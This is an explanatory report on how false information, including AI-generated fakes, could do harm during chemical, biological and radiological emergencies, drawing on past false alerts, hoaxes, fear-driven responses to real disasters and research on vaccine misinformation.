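# AI-generated false information during chemical, biological and radiological emergencies

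## What must people know in a chemical, biological or radiological emergency?

A CBRN emergency is an accident, attack or outbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Examples include a leaking chlorine tank, a measles outbreak and a damaged nuclear reactor. People nearby can usually protect themselves if they take the right steps early. Emergency planners use the term "protective action" for any step that reduces exposure or harm, such as sheltering indoors, evacuating, washing or keeping away from other people.

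Most people learn which protective action to take from messages such as phone alerts, press conferences or posts forwarded by neighbours. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, makes any of these easy to fake. Regulators from 55 countries discussed the problem at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in June 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project, which took part (IGP, 2025). The damage a false message could do depends first on what the true message would have told people, which differs considerably between hazards.

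### A toxic gas release

In *What to Do in a Chemical Emergency*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises people to get away from the release, get the chemical off their bodies, and get help. They should undress and shower, ideally within the first ten minutes, without waiting to find out which chemical it was. Anyone who cannot shower should wipe off as much of the chemical as possible.

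Sometimes it is safer to stay put than to get away. If gas is leaking inside a building, people who have breathed it should go out into fresh air. People caught outdoors should move away from the release, upwind if they can. But someone who is already indoors when a cloud drifts down the street may be better off staying there. *Shelter-in-place*, a page for residents of the Canadian rural municipality of Lorne, explains that once gas surrounds a building, leaving means walking through it. Walls slow the air coming in, and any gas that enters is diluted by the air inside. The protection is temporary, and the municipality recommends sheltering for releases of three hours or less, except when the gas is flammable, such as propane.

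People sheltering indoors must also know how to keep outside air out. *Shelter-in-Place for Chemical Hazard*, a leaflet from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, tells people to lock doors and windows for a tighter seal, turn off fans, heating and air conditioning, close the fireplace damper, and tape plastic over the windows of an inner room. A person who opens a window to clear the smell lets the gas in.

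After a toxic release, local officials have to choose between evacuating people and having them shelter in place. FEMA describes this as one of the most consequential decisions they face, often a difficult one, and one they generally have to make quickly. In October 2026, an error during a transfer in Toledo, Ohio, released glycidyl methacrylate, an irritant used in plastics and paints, from a 5,500-gallon tank. ABC News' *Chemical tank explosion prompts evacuation, shelter-in-place orders in Ohio city* (2026) reports that at 10:48 p.m. the city told everyone within one mile, roughly 1,000 people, to evacuate. At 4:24 a.m. it ordered people within three miles to shelter in place, with windows closed and outside ventilation off. A family half a mile from the tank therefore had to leave, while a family a mile and a half away had to stay inside. A message that got only the distance wrong would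 have sent people out of closed houses and into the street. Both orders were still in force that afternoon, which suggests that the three-hour figure is a rule of thumb that officials will extend when they have to.

### An outbreak of a contagious disease

Outbreaks develop more slowly. A person with measles, for example, can infect others from about four days before the rash appears until about four days after it. The main protective action is isolation, which separates people who are ill from those who are not. Quarantine separates people who may have caught the disease but have no symptoms yet. Someone who suspects measles should stay at home and phone a clinic before going there, because an hour in a waiting room can expose everyone else in it. For people they have already met, a vaccine dose within three days of contact can still prevent the illness.

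When a false all-clear misleads infected people, the harm appears late and mostly in others. An infected person who goes to work because of the message may feel well all week. Their colleagues fall ill a week or two later, when nobody may remember the message. False alarms can also do harm, because healthy people who crowd into a clinic for tests they do not need can catch the disease there.

Isolation does not suit every outbreak. Inhaled anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so staying away from their families does little to help people who have breathed in the spores. They need antibiotics promptly. The public cannot know which advice applies until a laboratory has identified the microbe.

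### A release of radioactive material

After a reactor accident or the explosion of a "dirty bomb" (a device that scatters radioactive material), the first advice is usually to go indoors. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Radiation Emergencies* summarizes this as "Get Inside, Stay Inside, and Stay Tuned." Walls block much of the radiation. A brick or concrete building is best, but any building is better than being outside, and a car gives poor protection. Radioactive dust settles on roofs and outer walls, so the safest place is a basement or the middle of the building. The material becomes less radioactive over time, so CDC advises staying inside for at least 24 hours unless officials order an evacuation.

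People who were outdoors should take off their outer layer of clothing, wash, and put on clean clothes. Taking off the outer layer alone can remove up to 90% of the radioactive material on a person, and it needs no equipment.

CDC tells parents to stay where they are in a radiation emergency, even though they will want to drive to a child at school. The trip could expose both of them to dangerous levels of radiation, and the school will be keeping the child inside. Common sense can also mislead people about water. Boiling it kills germs but does not remove radioactive material, and until officials have test results, only bottled water is certain to be clean.

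Iodine tablets are probably the best-known remedy for radiation and one of the most misunderstood. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, absorbs both ordinary and radioactive iodine. A dose of potassium iodide fills the gland with ordinary iodine, leaving little room for radioactive iodine. According to CDC's *Potassium Iodide (KI)*, the tablets work best when people take them no more than 24 hours before or 4 hours after exposure. They protect only the thyroid, and only against radioactive iodine, which is most common in accidents at nuclear power plants. Most radiation emergencies will involve other materials. The tablets cannot undo damage, and they would not help after a nuclear explosion, because anyone who took in enough radioactive iodine to need them would already have received a deadly dose from the rest of the fallout.

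CDC recommends potassium iodide tablets mainly for people under 40 and for women who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and only on the instruction of officials or a healthcare provider. The tablets can cause allergic reactions, and taking too much can cause severe illness or death. The dose is 16 milligrams for a newborn and 130 for an adult, so parents who followed a message listing only the adult dose would give a newborn about eight times the right amount. Table salt is not a substitute, and eating large amounts of it could be harmful. CDC also warns that after a nuclear explosion, people who have taken a tablet may wrongly think they are protected, and people who have none may leave shelter to look for some. A rumour that a pharmacy across town has iodine could therefore draw people into danger even if it were true.

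### Why these emergencies depend on information

People can check much less for themselves in a chemical, biological or radiological emergency than in a flood or fire, where they can see the rising water or the smoke. Nobody can see or feel radiation at the levels that matter for most decisions, many toxic gases are colourless, and a contagious person may look well. Even when people can sense a hazard, they may not know what to do about it. The Toledo chemical had a noticeable smell, from which residents could tell that it was in the air but not whether to stay or leave.

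The people giving the advice often lack facts too. Fire crews need instruments to find the edge of a gas cloud, and laboratories may take hours or days to identify a microbe. CDC explains that officials weigh the wind, the extent of the disaster, the radiation levels and the state of the roads before ordering an evacuation in a radiation emergency. Early advice may therefore be late, vague or wrong, and honest officials may have to reverse it. A false message that contradicts the official one stands out less under those conditions than on an ordinary day.

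Fear adds to the difficulty, and it does not match the dose very well. In *The perception gap*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2012) describes surveys in which the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as more risky. Slovic attributes the public's ratings partly to trust in whoever manages the technology and partly to whether people feel a direct benefit from it.

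Toxicologists and the public tend to judge small chemical exposures differently. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic put the same questions to 170 toxicologists and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon, then checked the results in a US national sample of more than 3,000 people. Toxicologists hold that a chemical's harm depends on the dose. The public applied that idea to prescription drugs, but tended to sort other chemicals into safe and dangerous, and to treat even a small exposure to a dangerous one as almost certain to cause harm. Fewer than half of the Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter of the national sample, recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer. These surveys date from the early 1990s and measured general beliefs rather than behaviour in a crisis. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply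 with one another, and many doubted the animal tests on which their field relies, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole gap to public ignorance.

In an emergency, this kind of fear sends people to hospital, so responders have to plan for unexposed patients, people who seek testing or treatment although the hazard did not reach them. *Mass Casualty Decontamination Guidance and Psychosocial Aspects of CBRN Incident Management* reviews 19 guidance documents, ten of which describe how the public is likely to behave. The behaviour they mention most often is large numbers of people seeking treatment whether or not the incident has affected them. A false message that makes the danger zone seem larger would add to those numbers.

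### Between the warning and the action

People rarely act on a warning as soon as they get it. They check the news, ring a relative, or look out of the window to see what the neighbours are doing. Sociologists call this milling. It is reasonable, since people are being told to stop what they are doing by someone they don't know, but it takes time and leads them to sources that the authorities do not control. False information is most likely to mislead them during this period.

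How long the interval lasts depends partly on the warning. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) tested mobile alerts containing different amounts of information and found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation. They measured what people intended to do, not what they did in a real emergency. Still, the finding makes sense, because people have less reason to look elsewhere when a message answers their obvious questions.

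In *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message*, the warnings researcher Jeannette Sutton gives a small example of what happens when a message leaves gaps. During a wildfire in Oklahoma, an alert mentioned "hazardous materials" without explaining what they were. It also contained the word "EMERGENCY" in capitals, followed by the number 3, the start of a distance in miles. At least one reader took this for a grade of severity and announced on X that there was a "level 3 hazardous materials emergency." The account had few followers and little came of it. The false claim was a hurried reader's guess that looked official in print, and it arose without AI or any intent to deceive.

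People seem somewhat keener to check information in CBRN emergencies than in other emergencies. In the survey reported in *Municipal Risk Communication and Public Trust*, 80.8% of respondents given a hazardous materials scenario said they would be likely to seek more information from the emergency services, compared with 74.1% for a forest fire and 70.9% for a flood. These too are stated intentions. More worryingly, 41.0% said they would leave the house in the hazardous materials scenario if they felt in danger indoors, which could be the wrong move in a gas release. Only 25.8% said they would wait for instructions from the local authority if these took several hours to arrive.

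Not all the evidence supports milling as sociologists usually describe it. *A Walk in the Park?* reports an experiment with weather warnings in a virtual city, where receiving a warning made no difference to whether participants intended to look for more information. Those who felt more anxious did intend to look for more. A simulated storm may be too mild a test. But if anxiety drives the search, an invisible hazard should lead many people to look for information, so the disagreement matters less for CBRN emergencies than it first appears.

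### Kinds of false information, and how they could do harm

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads to deceive. *Managing Misinformation, Disinformation, and Rumours in CBRN Situations* (International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, 2025) uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. The broader sense is more practical in an emergency, when the person forwarding a message seldom knows who wrote it or why. An infodemic is a flood of information during an outbreak, some of it false, that makes reliable guidance hard to find. The term comes from public health, and *Handbook to combat CBRN disinformation* (Marelli and Diaz Garcia, 2022), a United Nations guide, applies it to COVID-19.

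Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has produced or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic audio, images or video that imitates a real person. Synthetic media are often harmless. For example, a health department might use AI to translate a genuine warning. Most of the false information in past emergencies was made without AI.

AI-generated falsehoods threaten the response to a CBRN emergency in three main ways. A false alert warns of a danger that does not exist, or gives the wrong place or time for a real one. False guidance is wrong advice about a real danger, such as advice to swallow iodine after a chlorine leak. Impersonation of an official, for example through a deepfake of a health minister, makes either kind of message seem official. A single video can combine these.

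A false message does harm only if someone makes it, it reaches people, they believe it, they act on it, and their action then hurts them or gets in the way of the response. Genuine warnings have to pass through much the same stages. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* summarises research in which people first receive, understand and believe a warning, and only then work out whether the risk applies to them and decide what to do. A warning, true or false, can fail at any of these points.

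Claims about AI and emergencies often use evidence about one of these steps as if it covered them all. A count of fake videos shows that people are making them. A large number of views shows that the videos are reaching an audience, though some viewers may take them as jokes. An experiment in which people rate a fake as credible is evidence that they might believe it, but not that they would leave a sealed house because of it. AI most clearly affects the first step, by reducing the cost and skill needed to make a plausible fake. Its effect on the later steps is much harder to establish.

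People can also cause trouble without fully believing a false message. If enough people who are unsure call the emergency number to check, they can tie up a line that injured people need. Frequent false alarms also lead to warning fatigue and make the government less credible, so a resident may be harmed months later by ignoring a real alert.

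## How have false alarms, hoaxes and fear overloaded past responses?

Emergency services struggled with false information and misplaced fear long before generative AI. The best records come from two false alarms that governments sent by mistake, in Hawaii in 2018 and in Ontario in 2020. Everyone in the area got the same message at about the same time, and investigators later reconstructed events minute by minute. People are likely to believe an official alert more readily than a stranger's post, so the response in these cases is probably close to the largest a false message could get when nothing has happened.

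### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands. It told people to take shelter immediately and ended with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The text did not mention a nuclear warhead, but North Korea had been testing missiles and Hawaii had begun monthly drills of its warning system.

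*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents preliminary findings from an investigation of the alert by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone networks in the United States. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recording over the phone. The recording began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise," but also included the sentence "this is not a drill." One officer reported hearing only that sentence, selected the template for a live alert, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The other officers who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise, but the agency's procedures did not require any of them to approve the alert.

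The agency knew about the mistake almost at once but took much longer to tell the public. The officer's own phone sounded at 8:08, and a minute later the agency's director told the governor that the alert was false. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but sent nothing to the people who had already received it. The agency posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor reposted it at 8:24, and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. The agency did not send a correction over the alert system itself until 8:45, 38 minutes after the original alert. It had no text ready for one, and staff spent part of the time working out which category of message to use.

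During Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, people phoned to ask whether it was real. Honolulu's police chief said that the dispatch centre had received more than 5,500 calls and answered only about 3,000, according to Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018). The Garden Island, a local newspaper, reported a later police count of 2,000 calls in the 38 minutes before the correction. The two figures may cover different periods. On the island of Hawaii, dispatchers took 1,119 calls about the alert, 550 of them before the correction at 8:45, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported. If calls on Oahu, where Honolulu is, followed the same pattern, about half came after the correction.

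Neither island reported a major emergency that morning, which was lucky, given how many callers on Oahu could not get through.

The calls also hindered the correction, though it is not clear by how much. The state's review concluded that key officials could not reach one another because the wireless networks were saturated. The FCC's investigators put more weight on the emergency agency's small staff, who could not keep up with incoming calls. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), the investigators also learned that nobody at the agency had reported using the priority phone service that the federal government provides for such situations.

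In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, CDC researchers Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) studied how people on Twitter reacted to a false missile alert in Hawaii. They found 127,125 tweets by searching for words such as "missile and Hawaii" and "shelter," then removed reposts, leaving 14,530. They compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was true and expressed fear. Afterward, they also blamed the authorities, complained that they had not known how to shelter from a missile, and asked how they could trust the next alert.

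People posted more tweets after the correction (8,650) than before it (5,880), so here too a correction did not end the demand for attention. The study is limited as a record of behaviour because its keyword search would have picked up people watching from elsewhere, the researchers had to judge sincerity from a line or two of text, and a frightened tweet doesn't show what the person who wrote it did next.

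### The Pickering nuclear alert

Two years later, Ontario made a similar mistake. At 7:23 a.m. on Sunday 12 January 2020, about 10 million people received an alert about an incident at the Pickering Nuclear Generating Station, east of Toronto. Emergency Management Ontario's *Public Safety Alerting in Ontario* (2020) explains that a duty officer was testing the alert system at the start of a shift. The officer logged in to the live system and, believing they had switched to the training version, sent a ready-made message about a nuclear incident.

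The officer recognised the error immediately, but the public waited even longer for a correction than in Hawaii. The timeline comes from an independent review published by the federal regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2020). After 43 minutes, the plant's operator, Ontario Power Generation, tweeted that the alert was false. The regulator did so after 83 minutes, and the province sent a second alert after 108. Provincial staff had no authority to withdraw the message and no template for a correction. Some supervisors also worried about interrupting everyone's phones and televisions a second time.

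At 1:21 that morning, one of the plant's reactors, already shut down for maintenance, had briefly lost power to some of its equipment. This was unrelated to the alert, but news of it confused senior provincial officials about whether something had really happened. Large industrial sites often have minor faults, so one might well coincide with a hoax about an accident there and make the hoax more believable.

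Residents who tried to check with the regulator had little success. Within half an hour of the alert, its technical staff reported that the website could not handle the traffic. The site did not carry the news until 1:37 p.m., and the regulator had to rely on social media until then.

Orders for iodine tablets are the clearest measure of how people responded. Residents near the plant can order potassium iodide through a website that the operator runs with local governments. The site usually receives between 100 and 200 orders a month, according to Global News' *Surge in iodide pill orders after false alarm at Pickering* (2020). On 12 and 13 January it received 32,388, the operator told CTV News, in *Nuclear scare prompts thousands of orders for potassium iodide pills*. That is more than 13 years of orders at the usual rate.

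This figure needs cautious interpretation. Windsor News Today's *Emergency Alert sent on January 12* (2020) reports that the alert itself said there was no abnormal release of radioactivity and that people near the plant did not need to do anything. By the second day, almost everyone must have known that there had been no incident at all. Many of the people ordering tablets had probably just been reminded that they lived near a reactor, and the website exists so that people can order a supply in advance. Taking a tablet that weekend would have been the harmful mistake, but nobody counted how many people did. Still, the orders show that a false message can create sudden demand for a medical product even when the message doesn't advise people to get the product and the authorities have denied the message.

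### The Columbian Chemicals hoax

The Hawaii and Ontario alerts were accidents, but on 11 September 2014 someone faked a chemical disaster in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Residents received a text message warning of toxic fumes from a local plant and urging them to seek shelter, the radio station KPEL reported in *Legal Repercussions For Those Who Call In Hoaxes On 9/11 Anniversary* (2014). Twitter accounts posted about an explosion at the plant and shared what looked like a screenshot of CNN's website. A video appeared to show the terrorist group ISIS claiming responsibility.

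The journalist Adrian Chen later traced the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that paid people to post pro-Russian propaganda under invented identities. OODA Loop's *Inside Internet Research Agency, an army of pro-Kremlin trolls* (2015) quotes Chen's account of how the hoaxers built working copies of the websites of Louisiana newspapers and television stations, filmed a video, and created a Wikipedia page that cited it. Dozens of fake accounts posted for hours. Chen told PBS News Hour, in *Why are Russian trolls spreading online hoaxes in the U.S.*, that the agency also tried to spread a story about an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta.

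The hoax seems to have achieved very little despite the effort behind it. Birla Carbon, the plant's owner, denied it the same day in its *Statement on Hoax Regarding Toxic Gas Release* (2014), after residents had contacted the company about the text message. Their contact with the company is the best evidence that anyone nearby took the hoax seriously. There are no reports of crowded hospitals or an evacuation.

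Twitter data also suggest that the accounts posting about the Columbian Chemicals hoax were mostly talking among themselves. *#ColumbianChemicals Hoax* (Kodama, 2015), an analysis for the security company Recorded Future, counted nearly 5,000 posts by nearly 1,000 accounts. Some people who report a dramatic event ordinarily gain followers quickly, but about two-thirds of these accounts gained none, and only one gained more than ten. The accounts addressed many of their posts to national politicians and commentators, but none to the parish sheriff or the governor of Louisiana. Recorded Future sells this kind of analysis, and it looked for warning signs in a case it already knew to be a hoax. The method may therefore work less well on a new case, but the basic finding is believable.

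The hoaxers made the false content and texted some of it to residents, but few people passed it on. Generative AI would have saved them much of the work of making the cloned websites, video and posts. It would have done little to stop residents from finding out that the plant was intact, since they could drive past it or phone. A claim about an odourless gas or a radiation leak would have been harder to dismiss.

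### Fear after real events

Far more people have acted on fear when the accident or attack was real. In March 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, shoppers in many Chinese cities bought up table salt as rumours spread that its iodine would protect them from radiation and that fallout would soon contaminate salt made from seawater. Shops ran out, and some raised their prices several times over. The government announced that the country had ample reserves, mostly from inland sources, and within days some shoppers were queuing to return the salt.

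The salt could not have worked, because an adult would have had to eat nearly three kilograms of it, a fatal amount, to get as much iodine as one potassium iodide tablet provides. Chinese table salt then contained around 35 milligrams of iodine per kilogram, and an adult tablet contains about 100 milligrams. Most of the evidence for the episode comes from press reports of empty shelves and high prices, so nobody knows how many people took part. Some buyers probably did not believe the rumour but wanted salt for cooking and worried that others would buy it all.

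On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people. About 5,500 people went to hospitals and clinics, and an often-repeated estimate is that more than 4,000 of them had no clear signs of poisoning. Many people whom later writers have counted as merely worried had inhaled a little of the gas, so the attack's use as the standard example of unexposed patients overwhelming a health system is probably too simple. St. Luke's International Hospital alone saw 640 patients that day, and most of them had mild symptoms that sarin causes, such as narrowed pupils.

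These patients still put the hospital under great strain. Most made their own way there, so nobody had sorted them by urgency or removed contaminated clothing. Nearly a quarter of the St. Luke's staff who answered a later questionnaire reported symptoms themselves. For about three hours, doctors did not know for certain what they were treating. The strain did not depend on a false message. The people who came had good reason to worry, and they could find out whether they were ill only through a medical examination.

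In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. The radioactive caesium powder inside glowed blue in the dark, and people shared it with family and friends. Four people died. The authorities opened a screening centre in a football stadium, and over the following months they checked about 112,000 people, roughly a tenth of the city's population. About 249 of them, or one in 450, were contaminated.

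Staff could not have identified the contaminated people by their symptoms. Among the first 60,000 people they screened, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting or other complaints that resembled radiation sickness, but none of these 5,000 was contaminated. Fear drew people to the queue, but some residents also wanted the certificates that the authorities issued to those who passed the test, because hotels and airlines elsewhere in Brazil were turning away people from Goiânia.

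Far more people fled the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, than were advised to leave. Two days after the accident began on 28 March 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all. About 144,000 people left, or 39% of everyone living within 15 miles, according to a telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. Emergency planners use the term "evacuation shadow" for the departure of people outside the official zone, who may fill the roads that those inside it need.

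False information from officials played a part here. On the morning of 30 March, a helicopter crew measured a high radiation level directly above the plant's chimney. Regulators in Washington mistook it for a reading from beyond the plant's boundary and recommended an evacuation, and a county official announced on the radio that there might be one. The governor's office found that the recommendation was based on a mistake. By then, residents had heard the engineers, the regulators and the governor contradict one another for two days, so leaving was a reasonable decision for a family with a car and somewhere to go.

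### Did people panic?

Officials and journalists often attribute this kind of behaviour to panic. MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) described a "doomsday panic" in Hawaii, and McGinnis told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that the alert had caused "widespread panic" (*Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2018). The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, published the following week, used milder wording, describing "38 minutes of confusion, fear and uncertainty."

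The milder description fits the evidence better. Disaster sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli use "panic" for flight in which people stop thinking about the consequences or about anyone else. They have studied fires, earthquakes and bombings since the 1950s and have rarely found it. Survivors of the 2005 London Underground bombings mostly described strangers helping one another. MPR's own examples from Hawaii include parents huddling with their children in bathtubs and students running for cover inside university buildings. These people were following the alert's instruction to seek immediate shelter.

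Two studies of how people responded to the Hawaii alert appear to disagree. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed residents. Most had not sought shelter immediately and had looked for more information first, according to a summary in the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Sociologists call this milling and have described it after many other warnings. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the alert and concluded that most (136) had taken protective action.

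Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Gissing and Avci's "protective actions" included warning other people by phone (23 people), calling or texting to express emotions (22) and packing emergency supplies (17). Only 43 people said they had tried to shelter in the building they were in, and 15 had tried to leave a building to shelter elsewhere. Neither sample represents the population. Reporters look for people with a story to tell, so it is striking that only 21 of the 207 described themselves as panicked.

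Some people did behave dangerously. Honolulu police saw drivers speeding and running red lights, which can kill people whether or not it counts as panic. But the thousands who phoned the police had sensible questions, and the phone lines could not carry all their calls at once. Most people in the queues at Goiânia were also acting sensibly. A false message can overload a hospital or a switchboard by giving enough people the same reason to go or call, even if all of them are acting rationally.

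### Does a false alarm weaken the next warning?

Earlier disaster research has generally not found that false alarms make people disregard later warnings, according to Sarah DeYoung, who led the survey of Hawaii residents. After the Hawaii alert, people asked on Twitter how they could ever trust another one. Annoyed remarks like these are common after false alarms, but they are a poor guide to what people will do. McGinnis warned the Senate that lost trust could endanger people in a real emergency. DeYoung's respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning.

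Hurricanes provide a better test, because the same people must decide again within weeks or years whether to evacuate. In 1996 officials in South Carolina called for evacuations before two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, which both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents afterwards and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

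The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes tended to kill more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. A considerable strength of the study is that it measured deaths rather than intentions. However, it could not observe whether victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false warnings may differ in other ways.

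These results are compatible if the number of false alarms matters. People seem to forgive one false alarm, particularly when someone explains it, but to conclude after many that warnings are usually false. A single hoax would then do little lasting harm, while a campaign that produced a new false alert every week might do a good deal of it. It is also unclear who loses trust when an impostor issues the false alarm, because in all the studies the authorities issued the warnings themselves, and people knew whom to blame.

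### How a small share of a town could overload its hospitals

Suppose that a false message about a chemical leak circulates in a town of 200,000 people, telling anyone who has smelled something odd to go to hospital. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real event. The message reaches 10% of the residents, 20% of those believe it, and 25% of the believers act on it:

200,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1,000 extra arrivals

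If the town's hospitals can absorb 300 extra patients a day and 1,000 people come on the same day, the hospitals have 700 more patients than they can absorb, even though 99.5% of the town stayed away. The table shows what happens when two of the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Extra arrivals | Above capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1,000 | 700 |
| Belief doubles, from 20% to 40% | 2,000 | 1,700 |
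| Original belief, but a correction stops half the arrivals | 500 | 200 |
| Belief doubles and a correction stops half the arrivals | 1,000 | 700 |

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of arrivals. If belief doubles, a correction that stops half the arrivals only returns the number to where it started. To cut the original 1,000 arrivals to 300, a correction would have to stop 70% of them before they left home, which would be difficult after a 38-minute delay and harder after 108 minutes.

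AI could plausibly change some of these terms more than others. It could increase reach by producing many versions of a message, including in languages that local hoaxers do not speak, although the Columbian Chemicals accounts show that posting a lot does not guarantee readers. A convincing video or a familiar official's voice might increase belief. It is more doubtful that AI would change the share of believers who act, since that also depends on whether people have a car, children at home or a hospital nearby. AI might also weaken the correction, for example by surrounding it with fake denials, but authorities could use AI to draft and translate a correction faster.

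Hospital capacity is partly a matter of planning. At Goiânia the stadium kept most of those 112,000 people out of the emergency departments.

The example's 1,000 arrivals assume that one in every 20 people who see the message goes to hospital, which looks too high for a hoax about an event that has not happened. On Oahu, which has nearly a million residents, the police received at most about one call for every 180 people, and calling is much less trouble than travelling. Ontario's iodine orders came to about one for every 300 people who received the alert. Responses were this low even though both messages came from the government. After a real accident, 1,000 could easily be too low, given that a tenth of Goiânia queued for screening and 39% of the people around Three Mile Island left home. A false message that exaggerates a real leak is therefore likely to be much more dangerous than one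 that invents a leak.

### A fictional radiation scare in Denver

*Scenario Narrative 3*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a fictional case of this more dangerous kind through two radio interviews set in April 2026. CISA wrote it to start discussions and states that it does not represent the government's position.

In the story, an extremist group sets off a truck bomb outside a federal building in Denver, killing five people and injuring hundreds. The bomb releases no radiation, but the group then posts deepfake videos in which firefighters shout that their radiation alarms are sounding and doctors treat patients for radiation poisoning. Residents jam the roads out of the city, and people who fear they have been exposed fill the hospitals. Officials detect no radiation, but many residents doubt the measurements. Two days pass before researchers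 announce, with 99% certainty, that the videos are fake.

It is believable that hospitals would be crowded and that people would evacuate without orders, as the scenario describes, since similar things happened in Tokyo, in Goiânia and at Three Mile Island without any fake videos. The "citywide panic" that one of the characters describes is less believable. The story also can't count as evidence that deepfakes would have this effect, because it was written to illustrate their danger and assumes from the start that people would believe them.

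In the scenario, federal teams sent to show that there is no radiation arrive in full protective suits, as their procedures would require, and people who see them conclude that the government is hiding something. This is the scenario's most convincing detail, and it doesn't involve AI.

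## What does research on epidemics show about the harm false information does?

Most research on harm from false health information comes from epidemics, which last long enough for researchers to study people while they are still deciding what to do. Experiments can show whether a false claim changes what people intend to do. If researchers also know which false claims people saw, they can estimate the effect of those claims across a population. Surveys and case reports describe what happened in real outbreaks, including deaths, but rarely prove that false information was the cause.

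### Experiments on vaccine claims

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial run in Britain and the United States in September 2020, before either country offered a COVID-19 vaccine. About 4,000 people in each country said whether they would accept a vaccine, saw a handful of social media posts, and then answered again. Some, chosen at random, saw false or misleading posts that had recently circulated, while the others saw factual ones. Compared with the factual posts, the false ones reduced the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 9 points in each. Posts that sounded scientific were associated with larger declines.

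Because participants were randomly assigned, the false posts must have caused the drop. But the trial measured only what people intended a few minutes later, and someone who moved from "definitely" to leaning towards yes may well have still had the injection. The researchers also made sure everyone saw the posts, with no friend, doctor or news report to contradict them.

Other experiments have generally found modest effects. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. In one experiment it reviews, false stories about COVID-19 slightly reduced people's intention to get vaccinated but did not affect their other intentions. In another, reading a conspiracy theory made people less willing to keep their distance from others.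 This second result is closer to the decisions people face in a chemical or radiological emergency, because distancing is a protective action that people can start or stop immediately.

### What people saw on Facebook

How much a six-point effect matters depends on how many people see the posts. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tried to measure both persuasion and reach. In experiments with 18,725 people, they tested how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed intentions to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, early in the US vaccination campaign. Then they multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who viewed it.

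Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were the more persuasive kind, but few people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, they received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Headlines with false claims lowered intentions by about 1.5 percentage points when people read them. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so a rough version of the calculation is:

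8.7 million views ÷ 233 million users ≈ 0.037 views per user

0.037 × 1.5 points ≈ 0.06 points per user

The researchers' own estimate, which treats each link separately, was 0.05 points. For unflagged stories suggesting the vaccine was dangerous, it was 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

Many of the unflagged stories came from respected news organisations. The most viewed was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The Tribune acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article.

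The study shows that fact-checkers' flags covered very little of the content that mattered. A tool that detects AI-made content would have missed the doctor's story too, since nobody had fabricated anything. The study does not show that misinformation was harmless, because a misleading headline is misinformation in the broad sense.

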